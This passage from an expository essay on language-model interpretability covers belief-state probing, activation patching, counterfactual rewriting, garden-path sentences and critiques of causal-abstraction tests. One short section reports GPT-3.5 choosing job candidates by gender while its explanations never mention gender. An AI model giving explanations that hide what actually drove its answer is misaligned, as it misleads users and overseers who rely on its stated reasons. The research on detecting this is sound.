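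The edits didn't work for every process. When the researchers replaced the two-state agent with another kind, the edits closed 74 percent of the gap for one agent and 90 percent for the other. With the order of the agents reversed, the figures were 69 and −41 percent. In the negative case, the edit left the output further from the correct answer than no edit at all. Changing the edit so that it disturbed the other agent's belief less raised the −41 to only 14 percent, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why these cases fail. The editing method may be at fault. Even in the main experiment, the researchers had to work out how beliefs determine activations, because reversing a probe that reads beliefs from activations didn't work well.

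The experiment was also limited to editing the last position and checking the next prediction. The researchers didn't test whether the network would then update the new belief correctly, as it would have to after reading "muddy".

### Any stream of text can be two agents

A theorem by Ehrlich and colleagues states that any process that produces two streams of symbols, $x$ and $y$, can be described as two agents responding to each other. This makes it harder to find the agents behind an ordinary text by looking for separate beliefs about each one, even if networks keep such beliefs.

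The proof uses the rule that the probability of two events is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applied at every step, it gives

$$P(x_{1:L}, y_{1:L}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x_{<t}, y_{<t})\; P(x_t \mid y_t, x_{<t}, y_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ and $y_{<t}$ are the symbols before step $t$. The first factor describes an agent that looks at everything so far and produces the next $y$. The second describes an agent that also sees this $y$ and produces the next $x$. Neither needs to know the future, so both are possible agents, and together they produce exactly the original process. The choice to let $y$ go first is arbitrary.

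Suppose somebody splits a novel into its odd-numbered and even-numbered words. By the theorem, the novel can be described as a conversation between two agents, one who supplies the odd-numbered words and one who supplies the even-numbered ones. This description gives every sentence the correct probability, but nobody would think either agent is a character. Since a description in terms of agents always fits, a good fit is no evidence that the agents exist.

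Simplicity can count in favour of one description over the alternatives. The odd-word agent and the even-word agent would each have to remember nearly everything in the novel, so the split makes the description no simpler. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues arranged several agents in a ring, each passing symbols to the next. With five agents, separate beliefs take 40 numbers, while a single belief about all combinations takes 59,048. The networks' activations closely matched the separate beliefs. Networks can therefore find a compact division into agents if the process has one.

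But several divisions may be economical, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a network would use. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine where one agent ends and another begins. Even with the division fixed, infinitely many inner mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with Eli's coins. A researcher who wants to edit "the belief about Anna" has to decide what belongs to Anna before the statistics of the text can help.

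Stories also lack the complete record that made the beliefs separable. When the researchers hid one agent's symbols, the beliefs about the two agents became entangled. In one process, 8 numbers had captured 95 percent of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs, but with the symbols hidden, 22 were needed. Novels routinely leave out exchanges between characters. For example, Anna and Ben may have spoken on the phone before the first sentence, so a reader who changes their mind about what Anna knows should also change their mind about Ben.

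### Poker and text worlds

Games with hidden cards seem a natural next step, because the players must act on beliefs. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em poker. Each player has two private cards, and all players share the cards on the table.

The best probes identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98 percent accuracy, and linear probes did so with about 80 percent. The hand type follows directly from cards in the network's input, so identifying it doesn't require a belief about anything hidden. In a second experiment, the researchers hid every private card except the first player's and trained a probe to estimate that player's chance of winning. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with values from simulations, so they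 accounted for about 35 percent of the variation.

A chance of winning also only summarizes the full belief. Before any shared cards appear, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ ways to deal private cards to the first player's five opponents. Two beliefs about those cards could give the same chance of winning but different predictions about who will raise. Kamel and colleagues' programme includes editing the network along the directions their probes find, but they report no results from such edits.

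Poker could support a well-posed test, because the rules of dealing determine the initial probability of every combination of unseen cards. How a raise changes those probabilities depends on how the players behave, so even a game with fixed rules supplies only part of what a belief state needs. Kamel and colleagues could in principle calculate the change because they wrote the programs that play, including how often each player bluffs, but they would have to estimate it for human players.

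In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write its state as text. They used the text adventure TextWorld and a similar simulated environment, ScienceWorld. The model writes a list of facts from the history of a game. It then uses that list and the player's next command to write an updated list, from which it predicts what the player will see.

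In the strict version, the model can't look at the history again after writing the first list, while in the leaky version it can. Gao and colleagues prove that if a strict model predicts the next observation perfectly, its list must contain everything from the history that matters for that prediction. This doesn't hold for a leaky model, which could write the same useless list every time and still predict perfectly from the history.

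The table shows results for two sizes of the language model Qwen3. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the model's facts that are correct with the share of the required facts that it includes. For the written state, the researchers checked the facts against the simulator's hidden record.

| Model and task | Next observation, leaky | Next observation, strict | Written state, leaky | Written state, strict |
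|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TextWorld, hardest cases | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| 32B, TextWorld, hardest cases | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| 4B, ScienceWorld, hardest cases | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
| 4B, TextWorld, nine steps ahead | 0.433 | 0.570 | 0.106 | 0.210 |

In the first row, the strict model has a better state but a slightly worse prediction. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model's stated beliefs are good, or that it relies on them. The strict states are also far from perfect, since the smaller model's score nine steps ahead doubles but reaches only 0.21.

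A strict model would be unusually easy to test by intervention. A researcher could change "the chest is closed" to "the chest is open" in the written state, without finding the right activations, and then compare the model's next observation with the simulator's. Gao and colleagues didn't do this. Their states are also less like beliefs than the name implies. Each state is a list of facts without probabilities, and in the evaluation the model wrote only one list for each history. The model could record that the key is in the kitchen, but not that it is there with probability 0.7.

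### Where would the probabilities come from?

All of the successful edits had a known generator. Sarfati and colleagues chose the normal distributions, and Ehrlich and colleagues wrote the agents. This gave them the three things they needed to calculate a right answer:

- a list of possible states
- a prior, the probability of each state before the evidence
- likelihoods, the probability of each observation given a state

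Ordinary text comes with none of these. I chose the two entries in the list for "bank", which could also have included a blood bank or a bank of fog. The prior of 0.7 for a business might suit a newspaper but would be too high for an angling magazine. One could check such a number by counting how often the bank turned out to be a business in many similar passages, but somebody would have to decide which passages are similar.

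The prior does not affect the answer of 0.162, because the edit replaces it with new probabilities for the two readings. It matters again once the prediction depends on something the edit leaves unchanged, such as whether the bank is closed.

The likelihoods are a more serious problem. If one researcher thinks "muddy" follows with probability 0.2 when the bank is a riverbank, and another thinks 0.1, the correct answers after the edit are 0.162 for the first and 0.082 for the second. A network that outputs 0.082 fails the first researcher's test and passes the second's. As with predictive states, nobody can settle which likelihood is right by counting.

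The definition by Teoh and colleagues doesn't require a list of states, so any source of text with definite probabilities has belief states in their sense, even if its world is partly undefined. But such a belief state is in effect a predictive state rather than a distribution over states of the world. In prose, it changes with almost every detail of wording, and it has no "riverbank" component that a researcher could raise to 0.8.

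A better reply is to take the likelihoods from the network itself. The researcher could replace "bank" with "savings bank" in one copy of the passage and "river bank" in another, and record how probable the network makes "muddy" after each. Suppose the results are 0.01 and 0.2, and the probability in the original passage is 0.067. The network's belief in the river is then

$$\frac{0.067 - 0.01}{0.2 - 0.01} = 0.3.$$

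If an edit is supposed to raise this to 0.8, the output should become 0.162. The researcher knows this number before the edit, and the network's actual output could differ from it.

Other words can serve as checks too. Suppose "steep" has a probability of 0.001 after "savings bank" and 0.05 after "river bank". If the network's belief in "river bank" is 0.3, the probability of "steep" in the original passage should be 0.0157, and editing the belief to 0.8 should raise it to 0.0402. A researcher can also compare words before editing anything. If "muddy" implies a belief of 0.3 but "steep" implies 0.6, either the network has no single belief about the bank or the list of readings is incomplete.

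None of the experiments above ran this test on prose. Sarfati and colleagues come closest in one respect, because they edited a model trained on ordinary text, but they describe extending their method to natural language as an open problem. The test would also be narrower than the one in Othello, because it checks only whether the network's predictions are consistent with one another. A network that made absurd predictions about riverbanks could pass as long as it made them consistently.

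It also depends on the rewritten passages. Adding "river" should change only what "bank" means, but it also gives the network a word about water and suggests that the writer thought the meaning needed clarifying. Either could make "muddy" more likely than it would be after a plain "bank" that meant a riverbank. The likelihood of 0.2 would then be too high, and a network that handled the edit correctly would appear to fall short.

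## What can be tested on ordinary text when no world state is given?

The proposed test with "muddy" uses the network's responses to two rewritten passages in place of likelihoods that nobody could count. A researcher can also use rewriting in place of a world state. Instead of describing a state in which the bank is open, the researcher writes a counterfactual text, a version of the passage with one chosen feature changed. If an edit to the activations works, the edited network should continue the original text as the unedited network continues the counterfactual one. This comparison doesn't require a list of possible situations or a record of what happened at the bank.

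Passing an intervention test can support claims of different strengths. If changing certain activations changes the output as predicted, the test may show only that the network uses a variable. If the same edit also works in new texts and for new questions, the variable generalises. Whether the test also shows that the variable stands for a fact in the world of the text depends on where the right answer came from.

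### Copying activations from one text into another

Researchers usually make this comparison with an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Take the original text "The bank was closed. When Ben got there, the doors were", and a counterfactual text with "open" in place of "closed". The researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the original and record the probability of each next word.
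2. Run it on the counterfactual text, record the probabilities again, and store the activations from one place, such as the word "open" in layer 10.
3. Run it on the original once more, but overwrite the activations for "closed" in layer 10 with the stored ones, then let the later layers finish.
4. Compare the output of this last run with the output for the counterfactual text.

Write $x$ for the original, $x'$ for the counterfactual text, $h$ for the activations at the chosen place, and $f$ for the network's output. The test is whether

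$$f(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')) \approx f(x').$$

Suppose the network gives "locked" a probability of 0.6 after the original text and 0.1 after the counterfactual text. If the probability falls to 0.12 after the copy, the edit has nearly succeeded, and if it stays at 0.6, the edit has failed. Nobody had to decide how often an open bank has locked doors, because the edit target comes from the counterfactual text and the continuation rule comes from the network's own behaviour.

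As with "muddy", a pass shows only that the network's predictions are consistent, even if it wrongly expects locked doors at every open bank.

Copying some sets of activations guarantees that the test succeeds. If a researcher copies a whole layer's activations at every position, the later layers receive what they would have received from the counterfactual text, so the output has to match. Copying the last layer's activations at the last position also guarantees a match, because those activations already determine the prediction. The test can fail only if the researcher copies less than this. Even then, a match can be too easy to find if the researcher can search freely for the right place to copy or use any mapping from activations to variables.

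Prakash and colleagues avoided this weakness by pairing stories so that a successful copy should produce "beer", which is not the right answer for either story on its own. Li and colleagues also spliced activations from two texts in the beaker experiment, but there the rules for beakers determined which instructions were correct.

Copying has the practical advantage that a researcher doesn't need to find a complete state in the activations, which may not contain one. Tang and colleagues report that even in Llama-3.1-70B, probes on the last word's activations did not recover the contents of all the boxes.

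### Who writes the counterfactual text?

A researcher can flip one Othello disc and leave the rest of the board unchanged, but a writer who changes one word of a passage can't rely on everything else staying the same. In "Anna told Ben that the bank was closed. He went anyway", replacing "closed" with "open" makes "anyway" puzzling, and the network may respond to the odd wording instead of the bank. If the writer also replaces "anyway" with "at once", Ben is now in a hurry. The rewrite also changes what Anna said, which the researcher may not have intended. Whoever writes the second text must therefore choose among the many possible worlds that could follow the edit.

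For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to do this writing, starting from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Each rewrite had to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and keep everything else the same. A review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter might become one with terrible lobster and the same decor and waiter. With the rewrites, the collection grew to 15,089 texts.

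Five other workers then labelled every aspect of each text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. For 99 percent of the edits, at least three of the five labels matched the edit's goal. For 88 percent of the texts, at least three workers agreed on the number of stars. To keep the remaining disagreement out of their tests, the researchers put all versions of a review into the training data if the workers reached no majority on any version.

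Each comparison isolates one aspect by using two versions of a review whose labels differ only for that aspect. There are 9,768 such pairs. But this controls only the four labeled aspects. Length, politeness and details about the price could all have changed without affecting any label. Many edits also replaced a large part of the review. The distances between originals and rewrites cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different).

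Even a perfect rewrite of a review would be only one of several possible versions. Abraham and colleagues define the effect of an aspect as an average over the reviews that the same diner might have written if, say, the food had been worse. A crowdworker who wasn't at the restaurant guesses at one such review. The real diner might have left before noticing the decor and so not mentioned it.

The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star ratings. The table shows how much the ratings rose, on average, when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

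| Aspect | Workers' ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, although BERT's ratings change about 45 percent more with service than the workers' do. The correct effect of an edit to BERT's activations is the one in BERT's column. An edit from bad to good service should therefore raise BERT's rating by 1.42 stars on average. An edit that raised it by 0.98 stars would fail the test, even though it would match the average change in the workers' ratings.

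The dataset was mainly for checking methods meant to explain a model's behaviour, some of which edit activations. One of them, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to read an aspect from the activations and then removes the direction the classifier uses. If it works, the model should respond to the original review as it does to a rewritten one that doesn't mention the aspect. Abraham and colleagues compared each method's predicted effects with the actual change in BERT's output.

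Most of the methods did worse than a simple baseline that uses BERT's output for an unrelated review with the desired labels. INLP predicted the direction of the changes as well as the baseline did, but not their size. The comparison covers many reviews, so a method that passed would support a claim about restaurant reviews in general. That claim would still be about what BERT does with words about noise, because nobody measured how loud any restaurant was.

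Later researchers have used language models to rewrite the text. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' explanations of their answers mention what influenced those answers. A second model lists the concepts in a question, suggests other values for each one, and rewrites the question with one value changed. It also writes versions from which a reader can't determine the value.

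In their opening example, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. This is strong evidence that the model used gender, because the two versions differ in little else.

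Most concepts are harder to separate. Matton and colleagues assume that each one can change without affecting the others, but changing a candidate's age from 54 to 22 makes "20 years of experience" impossible. The second model also decides which concepts the question contains, so its omissions and writing mistakes become part of the standard. The method compares only answers to whole questions, without copying activations, so it can show that a concept affects the answer but not where the network represents it.

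### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Another approach is to have the edited model write the counterfactual text. Suppose a researcher edits a model after it has written a paragraph, then has it write the paragraph again. The new version may differ because of the edit or because the model picks its words at random. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate these two causes by using the same randomness both times.

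They describe each random choice as a contest. Before choosing word $t$, the network computes a score $\ell_t(w)$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary. The sampler adds a random number $U_t(w)$ to each score, and the word with the highest total wins:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \left[\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\right].$$

If the random numbers are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, each word is chosen with exactly the probability the network assigns it. To find out what an edited network would have written, the researcher keeps the same random numbers and replaces only the original network's scores with the edited network's.

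For an existing text, nobody knows the random numbers, but the text limits what they can have been. At each position, the algorithm draws a total for the word that appeared, then draws totals for the other words, all below it. Subtracting each word's score from its total gives a possible set of random numbers. Each set gives one counterfactual text, so repeated draws give a probability distribution over what the edited model would have written.

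That distribution depends on an assumption we can't confirm from the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "Anna told Ben that the bank was", a model gives "closed" a probability of 0.5, and "open" and "busy" 0.25 each. An edit to the model swaps the probabilities of "closed" and "open" and leaves "busy" at 0.25. If the original model wrote "busy", the probabilities don't determine whether the edited model would have written it too.

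The Gumbel method gives "yes" with probability 0.8. Another standard way to sample divides a line into segments as long as the probabilities and picks a random point on it. If the segments are in the order "closed", "open", "busy", the "busy" segment doesn't move, so every point that gave "busy" before the edit still does. If the order is "closed", "busy", "open", all of those points now give "open".

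| How the sampler chooses | Chance that "busy" stays |
|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 80% |
| Line, with "busy" last | 100% |
| Line, with "busy" in the middle | 0% |

All three samplers produce the same probabilities before the edit and the same probabilities after it. They differ only in which text from before the edit they pair with which text from after it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler chooses among more than two words by adding independent noise from one distribution to every score and picking the highest total, the noise must be Gumbel noise. They justify that kind of sampler by its simplicity and its long use in research on human choice, and acknowledge alternatives.

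With the sampler fixed, they measured the side effects of several edits. They prompted GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b with the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences and generated up to 25 more tokens, producing 500 sentences for each pair of an original and an edited model. Almost none of these sentences should have anything to do with the edit, so the edit should change them very little.

The two most precise edits used MEMIT, which changes a model's weights to alter one fact. One changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and the other changed the koala's home from Australia to New Zealand. Both still changed the unrelated sentences by 10 to 15 percent. Pushing activations towards honesty or biographies of women changed those sentences more, as did training a model to follow instructions. A single different word can change everything after it, because the model generates each word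 from the text so far, including its own output.

Ravfogel and colleagues also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6 percent placed it in Rome and 45.4 percent still placed it in Paris. Text generated with new random numbers might mention Rome more often, because the counterfactuals reused random numbers that had already led the original model to choose "Paris."

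Other details changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder changed from a man with a French name to a pope. The researchers treat this as a sign that the edit was not minimal, but a pope might well have founded a Louvre in Rome. Their method gives a well-posed answer to what the edited model would have written with the same random numbers. It doesn't address whether a text about a Roman Louvre ought to mention a pope, which is a question about the world. A good result would show that an edit changes little besides its target, but not that the target represents the Louvre's location.

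### Sentences that change their meaning halfway

Some texts have two readings, each of which implies definite predictions about the next word. Psychologists call them garden-path sentences, because they lead readers towards one reading and then force them to accept another. Most readers of "After the politician signed the bill" take the bill as what the politician signed and expect a comma. If the next word is "was", as in "After the politician signed the bill was law", the bill must be the subject of a new clause.

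Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used such sentences to test whether a network represents both readings. They adapted 24 sentences of each of three types and dropped one type because neither of the expected next words was likely enough. They wrote unambiguous versions of the others by changing the verb. "Reject" needs an object, so "rejected the bill" forces the first reading, while "arrived" forces the second.

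They counted the network as preferring the first reading if it gave a comma a higher probability than "was". For sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", they used a full stop instead of a comma. A single word is a rough measure because many others could continue either reading, but it gave them a definite output to predict.

Most of the analysis concerns Pythia-70m, a very small language model. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hand-labelled the features that most influenced the choice between the two next words, 65 for one type of sentence and 155 for the other. Many responded only to particular words, but some detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

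To push the network towards the second reading of the sentence about the bill, they set the subject features to 2.0 at "bill" and the object features to zero. They also set the end-of-clause features to 2.0 at "signed" and to zero at "bill". The network then gave "was" a higher probability than a comma. The opposite kind of edit made it treat the song as the object of "knew", though it had originally favoured the other reading. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect.

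This is good evidence that the network uses these features to choose the next word, but they are far from a full account of how it chooses. Hanna and Mueller measured how well the selected features reproduce the whole network's preference, where 1 is a perfect match, and got 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other. The value of 2.0 is also well above the features' average activation on the ambiguous sentences (0.27 to 0.41), so the edit may have created activations that no sentence produces.

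Before any edit, features for both readings were active at once, with more than half of each group active on average. A probe for sentence structure also gave both readings a moderate probability. The network therefore seems to keep the rejected reading available, much as an information state keeps every situation that a text allows.

Hanna and Mueller then asked questions about the completed sentences, such as who fed whom or who smiled. Pythia gave the same answer too often to be useful, so they used the larger Gemma-2-2b, which answered 83 percent correctly for one type and 71 percent for the other. Guessing would get 50 percent. The features that influenced these answers overlapped by at most 0.2 percent with those that had predicted the next word, and editing the features for the two readings barely changed the answers. So in Gemma, a variable that affects the next word did not generalise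 to questions about what happened.

Two later papers also use garden-path sentences. *Priors in Time* (2025) measures how similar the features are across parts of 50 such sentences written by GPT-5, which is evidence about what activations encode rather than what the network uses. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters to see whether the rejected reading affects the text that follows.

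Ding's main example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The word "ran" shows that the deer is not the object of "hunted". After such a sentence, the model reads the beginning of another, such as "While the nurse washed". Ding measured how strongly it prefers to continue with the baby as the object:

$$L = \log P(\text{washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{washed, the baby}).$$

To find out how much of this preference comes from the rejected reading, Ding needed a version of the first sentence without that reading. No single rewrite would do. Adding a comma after "hunted" removes the ambiguity, but it also shows the model a writer who uses commas. Replacing "hunted" with "slept" removes it too, but changes the verb. Ding used all four combinations:

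| | Without a comma | With a comma |
|---|---|---|
| "hunted" | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
| "slept" | $L_3$ | $L_4$ |

The effect of the rejected reading is then

$$A = (L_1 - L_3) - (L_2 - L_4).$$

The first bracket contains the effects of the verb and the rejected reading, and the second contains only the effect of the verb. The difference between them isolates the effect of the reading if the comma and the verb have no other joint effect. This difference averaged 0.72 over 22 models, which roughly doubles the odds of an object and is 76 percent of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. It was positive in all 22 models, both on these sentences and on a separate set.

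But the comma and the verb could have a joint effect. A model might learn that this writer leaves out commas after verbs like "hunted". Ding therefore tried "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", where "they" can't be an object. Compared with this sentence, the original still had an effect of 0.47, about two thirds as large as before. Such a test can't change only one feature, but each new control rules out another explanation.

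Ding then replaced activations to find out where the effect came from. A model that reads from left to right computes its activations for "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and never revises them. Replacing the activations for "the deer" removed almost all of the effect in the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models. The models use the role they first assigned to the deer, even though later activations encode the correct analysis. In 8 of 9 models, a statement that the text later corrects also kept influencing predictions. An edit at the newest word can therefore leave an older version of the same fact elsewhere that still influences predictions.

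The effect generalises across several sets of sentences, and weakly to a second type of garden path, but it is still a fact about grammar. "Ran" shows that the deer is not the object of "hunted", but it doesn't determine what the man was hunting, and he may have been hunting that same deer. These tests can have right answers because the sentence has a correct grammatical analysis even though it doesn't specify a world state.

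### A small world inside natural-sounding text

Researchers who want correct answers about the world, not only about the model, can write natural-sounding text around a small set of facts chosen in advance. Propositional probes, which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt presented in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2025), fit this approach. Such a probe reads a complete statement, such as "Ben is a nurse", from the activations instead of a single label. Researchers must first decide which people and properties the statements can mention. As with any probe, showing that the network uses this information also requires a successful edit to the activations.

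In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) altered 77 two-person conversations from existing datasets by hand to make 500, and generated another 2,114 with GPT-4 and fixed editing rules. The seven kinds of alteration include negating a statement, swapping two objects and changing a number. For example, when one speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, the reply changes from "he didn't" to "he did". A yes-or-no question then tests whether the model's answer reflects the change.

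The questions in the generated part cover only whether somebody put a given number, all, or some of the objects in a place. The part written by hand is more varied, but it includes an alteration only if two authors agreed that the answer was clear.

Even these small worlds need rules for interpreting words like "some" and "or". One alteration replaces "all grapefruits are in the playroom" with "some". In strict logic, "some" is true even if all of them are there, but the intended reading is "not all", which is how most listeners would understand it. Similarly, "apples or oranges" is meant as one or the other but not both. A model that answered by strict logic could lose points without having misunderstood the conversation.

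Vashistha and colleagues count a model as robust on a conversation if it answers correctly for the original and every altered version. Without extra training, no model was robust on more than 49 percent of the conversations altered by hand, although several got over 70 percent of the individual altered versions right. After training on the generated conversations, Llama-3.1-8B reached 59 percent. These are small or old models, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

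The researchers also used an interchange intervention. They ran a model on the altered conversation and copied one layer's activations into its run on the original, at the words that the two versions share. Write $x$ for the original conversation with its question, $\hat{x}$ for the altered one, $\hat{y}$ for the correct answer to the altered one, and $R_l$ for the activations in layer $l$. They measured

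$$\text{direct effect} = P(\hat{y} \mid x;\ R_l \leftarrow R_l(\hat{x})) - P(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

The copy excludes the altered word, so the answer can change only after the network has passed information about that word to other words. In one example, copying had little effect on a trained version of Phi-3.5-mini up to layer 16 but sharply raised the probability of the new answer at layer 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose at layer 5 and fell again after layer 15.

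These curves come from selected examples, and each copy covers all the shared words at once. They suggest how far information about an alteration has spread by a given layer, but they don't isolate a variable for the oranges' location. To test for such a variable, a researcher could copy a smaller part of the activations into a different conversation about the same garage, then ask several questions about it. The rules written for the garage would determine the right answers, so correct answers from the model could support the claim that the variable represents the oranges' location within that small invented world.

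## If the researcher chooses the state variables, can the test still fail?

Someone who writes the rules for an invented garage can decide in advance that its state consists of objects and their places. An ordinary story has no such rules, so a researcher has to choose both the variables and how to look for them in the activations. With enough freedom, some choice might pass an intervention test in any network. A pass would then be no evidence for the choice, because no result could have counted against it.

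Even in a closed domain, researchers have some choice of state variables. In Othello, linear probes worked only after researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $m$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then $s = cm$ is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Othello-GPT stores $s$ in a form that a linear probe can recover with a weighted sum. To recover the colour, the probe would have to calculate $c = sm$, but a weighted sum can't multiply two activations. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to move was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well on positions with white to move once its output was reversed.

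The labels "black" and "white" describe the same Othello board as "mine" and "yours" if we know whose turn it is. Changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" therefore has the same correct result as changing its colour, and the rules of the game still determine whether the edit worked. The choice of labels affected how easily researchers could find the variable, but not which moves were legal. In a story, choosing different variables can also change which outputs count as correct.

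### Maps that fit anything

Philosophers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object runs almost any program if we can match the object's physical states to the program's steps however we like. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer that the match must also hold under interventions. Changing a part of the system that corresponds to a variable must have the same effect as changing that variable in the program. But they acknowledge that their answer depends on which ways of matching parts to variables we allow.

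*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) analyzes tests in which a researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, then trains an alignment map $\phi$. This map is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, one or more of which should hold the chosen variable. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces those coordinates for one input with their values from a second input, then uses $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations. The network passes if its output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement, and the researcher can train the map until the outputs match.

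Their theorem states that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, a map that passes every such test exists for any algorithm and any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
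- The network already solves the task when nobody edits it.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. After the replacement, the untouched coordinates still identify the first input, and the replaced ones give the new value of the variable. The inverse map can use both to look up the algorithm's answer and return activations that produce it. Suppose a model correctly answers whether a bank's doors are locked. A researcher could propose an algorithm in which the answer reverses whenever somebody changes the colour of Ben's hat, and under the proof's conditions, some map would make it pass the test.

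The experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of number lists and must output true when the lists are equal in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. With the most complex map, a network with random weights gave the predicted answer after more than 80 percent of interventions.

Another task used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed variable was the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Before training, with random weights, the maps reached 100 percent for every model size. These networks couldn't do the task, so they didn't meet the theorem's last condition. The largest model began to solve it only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers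 was nearly perfect throughout training.

### Does a simpler map solve the problem?

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's own. Another reason to prefer them is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums, so they can easily use whatever a weighted sum can read. Geiger and colleagues report that, in the task with four lists, earlier researchers couldn't match the variables to groups of neurons until they rotated the coordinates.

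Sutter and colleagues object that networks may not store every variable linearly, so a test limited to linear representations could miss real variables. Small recurrent networks, for example, can store sequences nonlinearly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a large language model trained on ordinary text.

Another reply is to test the map on new cases. The perfect scores for the name task came from sentences the researchers had kept out of the map's training, but the names in those sentences had appeared in training. When the researchers tested a map on new names, it failed. New sentences alone were too easy a test because the map could still use what it had learned about particular names.

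Even a linear map that passes the test on new sentences can be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They searched Pythia-1b for a variable that obeyed it. Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, yet the edits still had a strong effect on held-out test sentences.

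A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and suppose the model writes "are" if another quantity $n$ is positive and "is" if it is negative. All the sentences have singular subjects, so let $n = -1$. The map uses the coordinates

$$u = g, \qquad v = n - g.$$

For a sentence about a man, $u = -1$ and $v = 0$. Copying $u = 1$ from a sentence about a woman without changing $v$ gives $n = u + v = 1$, so the model writes "are". The reverse edit gives $n = -3$, so the model writes "is". Both results obey the invented rule, although the model never used gender to choose the verb. The map linked two unrelated quantities by mixing them in $v$.

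The unedited model's output shows that this rule is wrong, because the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". That check doesn't help when the proposed algorithm also gives the right answers. *Parasite Features* describes such a case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. The proposed variable was whether to carry a one. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and edits with the new kind of map worked well.

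But when the researchers deleted the two-dimensional part of the activations that the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8 percent, compared with about 99.1 percent when they deleted random parts of the same size. The model therefore seems to add without this variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The researchers could also use the difference between carrying and not carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which is inconsistent with the variable being a carry.

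For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations from singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carry, however, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

### Changing what the commands mean

A researcher can also check whether the same method would have found a different set of states equally well. Jin and Rinard did this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) for a robot called Karel, which moves around an 8 by 8 grid. They trained a network with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs, each preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The training text never showed the grid between commands. After training, the network wrote a correct program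 for 92.4 percent of new sets of examples.

Jin and Rinard recorded the network's activations while it generated each program. They trained probes on these activations to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A good score could mean that the network had computed these states. It could also mean that the activations held only the starting grids and a list of commands, and that the probe had learned to execute the commands.

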